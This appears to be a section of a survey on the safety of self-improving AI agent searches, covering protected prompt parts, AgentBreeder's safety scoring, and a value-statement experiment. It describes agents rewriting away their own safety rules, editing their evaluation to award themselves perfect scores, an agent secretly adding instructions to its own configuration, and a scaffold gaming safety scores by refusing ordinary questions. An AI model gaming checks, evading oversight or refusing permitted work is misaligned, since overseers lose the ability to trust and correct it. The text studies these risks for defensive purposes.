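The fixed diagnosis prompt in the Darwin Gödel Machine limits the search, but it also lets people set lasting rules. If they added an instruction never to remove a check on file paths, the model that proposes changes would receive it in every iteration. Parent agents couldn't delete the instruction, though they might still violate it.

In DGM-H, the meta agent can rewrite its own instructions, so a safety rule written there might disappear in the next generation. This could happen by accident, for instance when an agent shortens a long prompt. Zhang and colleagues anticipated this problem. They said it would be hard to make a self-improving system keep the written principles built into it, and suggested adding a part that the system cannot modify and that can stop the rest of the system.

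Sheth and colleagues cite a case outside research in which an OpenClaw agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

According to *Hyperagents*, keeping the evaluation process and the rule for selecting parents fixed makes experiments safer and more stable but prevents the system from being fully self-modifiable. The paper describes letting agents edit both as a promising direction for future work.

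Letting agents edit the evaluation seems much riskier than letting them edit the selection rule. A bad selection rule may waste computation or favour the wrong lineages, but the scores still show how well each agent does. An agent that could edit the evaluation could give itself a perfect score, and researchers would need a separate test to find out whether anything had improved.

In the hyperagent experiments, keeping some parts fixed did not clearly reduce performance, as long as people adapted the diagnosis prompt to each new kind of task. Letting the search change those parts might help more in longer searches or with stronger models.

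The team warns that self-modifying systems could evolve much faster than people can audit them, and that sandboxes and controlled evaluations may become inadequate or impractical as the systems improve. They argue that people should weigh the benefits against the risks and decide how much they are willing to trust such systems without checking every decision, rather than judge safety only by absolute guarantees or complete understanding of the system.

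### Putting safety into the score

The safeguards so far restrict or monitor a search that rewards only performance. Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, made safety part of what the search rewards. Their method evolves scaffolds in which several model calls work together, and each generation goes through four steps:

1. The program tests new scaffolds on a capability benchmark and a safety benchmark.
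2. It turns each scaffold's name and code into an embedding and groups similar scaffolds into clusters. These replace the grid cells of MAP-Elites, so nobody has to choose the features in advance.
3. In each cluster, it finds the Pareto front for the two scores.
4. A meta agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, modifies one of these scaffolds or combines two.

The safety benchmark consists of harmful requests worded to get past a model's defences. Another model judges whether each response is safe, using yes/no questions based on the principles that Anthropic published for Claude. Rosser and Foerster also measured helpfulness on ordinary questions, to catch scaffolds that refuse everything. They ran a separate search of 20 generations for each of three capability benchmarks, with ten new scaffolds per generation, and then tested the results on 250 held-out samples per benchmark. The table compares the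 scaffolds they chose with the safest of the seven hand-written ones that started the search:

| Capability benchmark | Scaffold | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Safest hand-written | 71.4 | 40.8 | 85.2 |
| DROP | Chosen | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU | Safest hand-written | 79.2 | 40.8 | 85.2 |
| MMLU | Chosen | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA | Safest hand-written | 30.8 | 40.8 | 85.2 |
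| GPQA | Chosen | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |
| GPQA | Highest safety score | 31.2 | 95.2 | 49.6 |

Rosser and Foerster report that safety rose by 79.4% on average and by 110.7% at most, relative to the safest hand-written scaffold. Safety more than doubled in two runs but rose by only about 21% in the third, which is within the margin of error.

They also say that capability stayed level or improved. This is doubtful for the DROP scaffold, which had the largest safety gain. It scored 62.0, while the best hand-written scaffold for that benchmark scored 78.0. The MMLU scaffold is a better example of improving both safety and capability, although it became about nine points less helpful.

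The scaffold with the highest safety score, 95.2, achieved it trivially, because it tended to answer questions outside its own field with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". Its helpfulness was far below that of the hand-written scaffolds. Rosser and Foerster chose their best scaffolds by adding capability and safety, but excluded those that had gained safety in this way. Without that exclusion, the GPQA search would have favoured the refusing scaffold, with a total of 126.4, over the one they chose, with 86.0.

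*Evolution Under Fire* deals with this problem by minimising security risks only among scaffolds that meet a required level of usefulness. If the GPQA search had required a helpfulness score of at least 80, it would have ruled out the refusing scaffold, however safe it looked. People still have to decide where to set the minimum, and a minimum of 80 would also have excluded the chosen MMLU scaffold.

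Rosser and Foerster also reversed the safety score so that the search rewarded both capability and unsafe answers. The search then found scaffolds that were especially vulnerable to attack. This simulates a designer rewarding unsafe behaviour by mistake, but it doesn't show what happens when a search ignores safety. The AFlow experiment tested that more directly.

Including safety in the score works only for the kinds of safety that the benchmark covers. AgentBreeder measures how scaffolds respond to harmful requests, so a scaffold could score well and still write insecure tools. When a search selects for results on a safety test, researchers also need other safety tests that the search doesn't use, because of the risk of objective hacking.

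### Instructions about how to work

People can also try to guide a search through the agent's written instructions. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, tested whether a short statement of values changes the code an agent produces. They used Claude Opus 5 in the coding agent Claude Code. In each session, the agent improved a program for one task, starting from the version it had saved in the previous session. It could also write tools, but it could not change its own scaffold, and the experiment kept no archive of competing designs.

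The statements came from a theory of human values by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. "Openness" told the agent to prefer bold changes to small, safe ones, and "conservation" was its opposite. "Enhancement" and "transcendence", short for self-enhancement and self-transcendence, formed another opposing pair. One control version had a sentence saying the agent had no values, and another had unrelated text of similar length. Liang and colleagues ran each version ten times on each of six tasks, such as packing circles into a square and playing the game 2048. Each run had 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes.

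They measured the differences with Cliff's delta:

δ = P(a run with the values scores higher) − P(a control run scores higher)

A δ of 0 means that neither group tends to do better, and 1 means that every run with the values beats every control run. Compared with the agent that had no values, the pooled results on held-out data were:

| Statement | δ | p |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.38 | below 0.001 |
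| Enhancement | +0.08 | 0.653 |
| Unrelated text | −0.06 | 0.355 |
| Transcendence | −0.16 | 0.043 |
| Conservation | −0.27 | 0.003 |

If there are no ties, a δ of 0.38 means an openness run beats a control run 69% of the time. The effect varied by task, and openness was significantly better than no values on only two of the six.

The statements also changed how the programs worked. In a programming contest task that involved drawing a polygon that met certain conditions, all the openness programs used one of two newer search methods, while all the conservation programs kept the column-based search. Across the six tasks, openness produced longer and more complex code on average. When Liang and colleagues had models rate the code for two tasks, the openness programs were on average harder to maintain than the conservation programs, though the ratings overlapped.

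The instruction that raised scores also tended to produce code that would take human reviewers longer to check. Liang and colleagues suggest that a future search could evolve the value statements and select them by performance. Given these results, such a search might favour statements that lead to more complex code unless it also rewarded readability.

The experiment also had a simple protected part. The program restored the original values and safety rules before every session, so the agent's edits to them could not last. The rules were to check its work, stay in its workspace and leave the benchmark alone. In a separate test on the polygon task, the agent was free to revise its values. Its statements of them usually grew several times longer and became specific to the task, and the differences in score between them shrank to about a third.

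Liang and colleagues did not test whether any of the statements made the agent safer. Their tests included no malicious requests or hidden dangers, and no version without the safety rules for comparison. They acknowledge that a higher benchmark score does not show that an agent is safe or that its values are ethically better. The results also depend on the model. Openness kept its advantage over conservation with the cheaper Claude Sonnet but lost it with Claude Haiku.

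### Should safeguards come before more research?

Jeff Clune worked on Meta Agent Search, the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents. He and his colleagues argue that researchers can study such systems safely and that society could benefit much sooner if AI helped to improve AI. They think small sandboxed experiments let researchers find problems early and develop safeguards. They also argue that self-improvement could make agents safer or easier to understand if the evaluation rewarded those qualities. AgentBreeder offers some support for this. So does the search for a way to prevent fake tool calls, which found a partial solution as well as a hack.

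Zhang and colleagues say that the Darwin Gödel Machine stays within safe research boundaries because of the limits of current models and measures such as sandboxing. Their main SWE-bench run used a model from 2024, while newer searches have used much stronger models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Researchers therefore have to make the argument about model limits again for each new model.

Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems pose risks of their own and need dedicated safeguards from the start. Their main reason is that a safety test of one design may not apply to later ones. They write the expected harm of a design A, judged with what an observer knows at time t, as

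R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

where h is the harm and M_t is the observer's understanding at that time. A design passes if this risk is at most some limit ε. The system may later produce a design whose risk is above ε, even though the earlier one passed. Because an open-ended system has to keep producing designs that are hard to predict, Sheth and colleagues think people can't rely on foreseeing the dangerous ones.

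The formula describes how a safety assessment can go out of date, but not how often this happens. A design can also be unpredictable without being harmful. Sheth and colleagues describe open-ended systems as having no fixed objective, whereas most agent searches select for a benchmark score and stop within a few hundred steps. They say the same risks can appear in a weaker form in systems that are only partly open-ended.

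They also claim that speed, novelty and safety can't all be maximised at once. Their example is OpenClaw's public library of skills, which grew past 5,400 entries while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows that safety can fall behind when a system grows quickly, but it doesn't show that this always happens.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest, and both oppose careless deployment. In 2020, Clune co-wrote *Open questions in creating safe open-ended AI*, about the tension between creativity and control, and Sheth and colleagues build on it. Hughes and colleagues, who see open-endedness as essential for superhuman AI, also say that researchers must work on safety at the same time. The two sides disagree mainly about research. Sheth and colleagues want the risks addressed "preemptively before further development", although they say they don't want to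 restrict development broadly. Clune and colleagues continue to build more capable systems while they study the risks.

Experiments could settle part of this. *Harmony Harness* points out that agent-safety benchmarks mostly test agents that don't change. Researchers could run several archive searches with and without a safety score, testing every lineage as it grows. They could then rebuild by hand any design that had become less safe. If the hand-built version had the same fault, ordinary testing of each agent might be enough. If safety kept falling in ways that tests of individual design changes couldn't predict, Sheth and colleagues would have a stronger case for special safeguards.

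Researchers could also measure the limits of human review by planting harmful changes in an archive and counting how many reviewers find in a fixed time. They could then remove the harmful code, restart the search and check whether the fault comes back. Such tests could show how fast a search can run before people lose track of it, but people would still have to decide how much risk to accept for faster progress.
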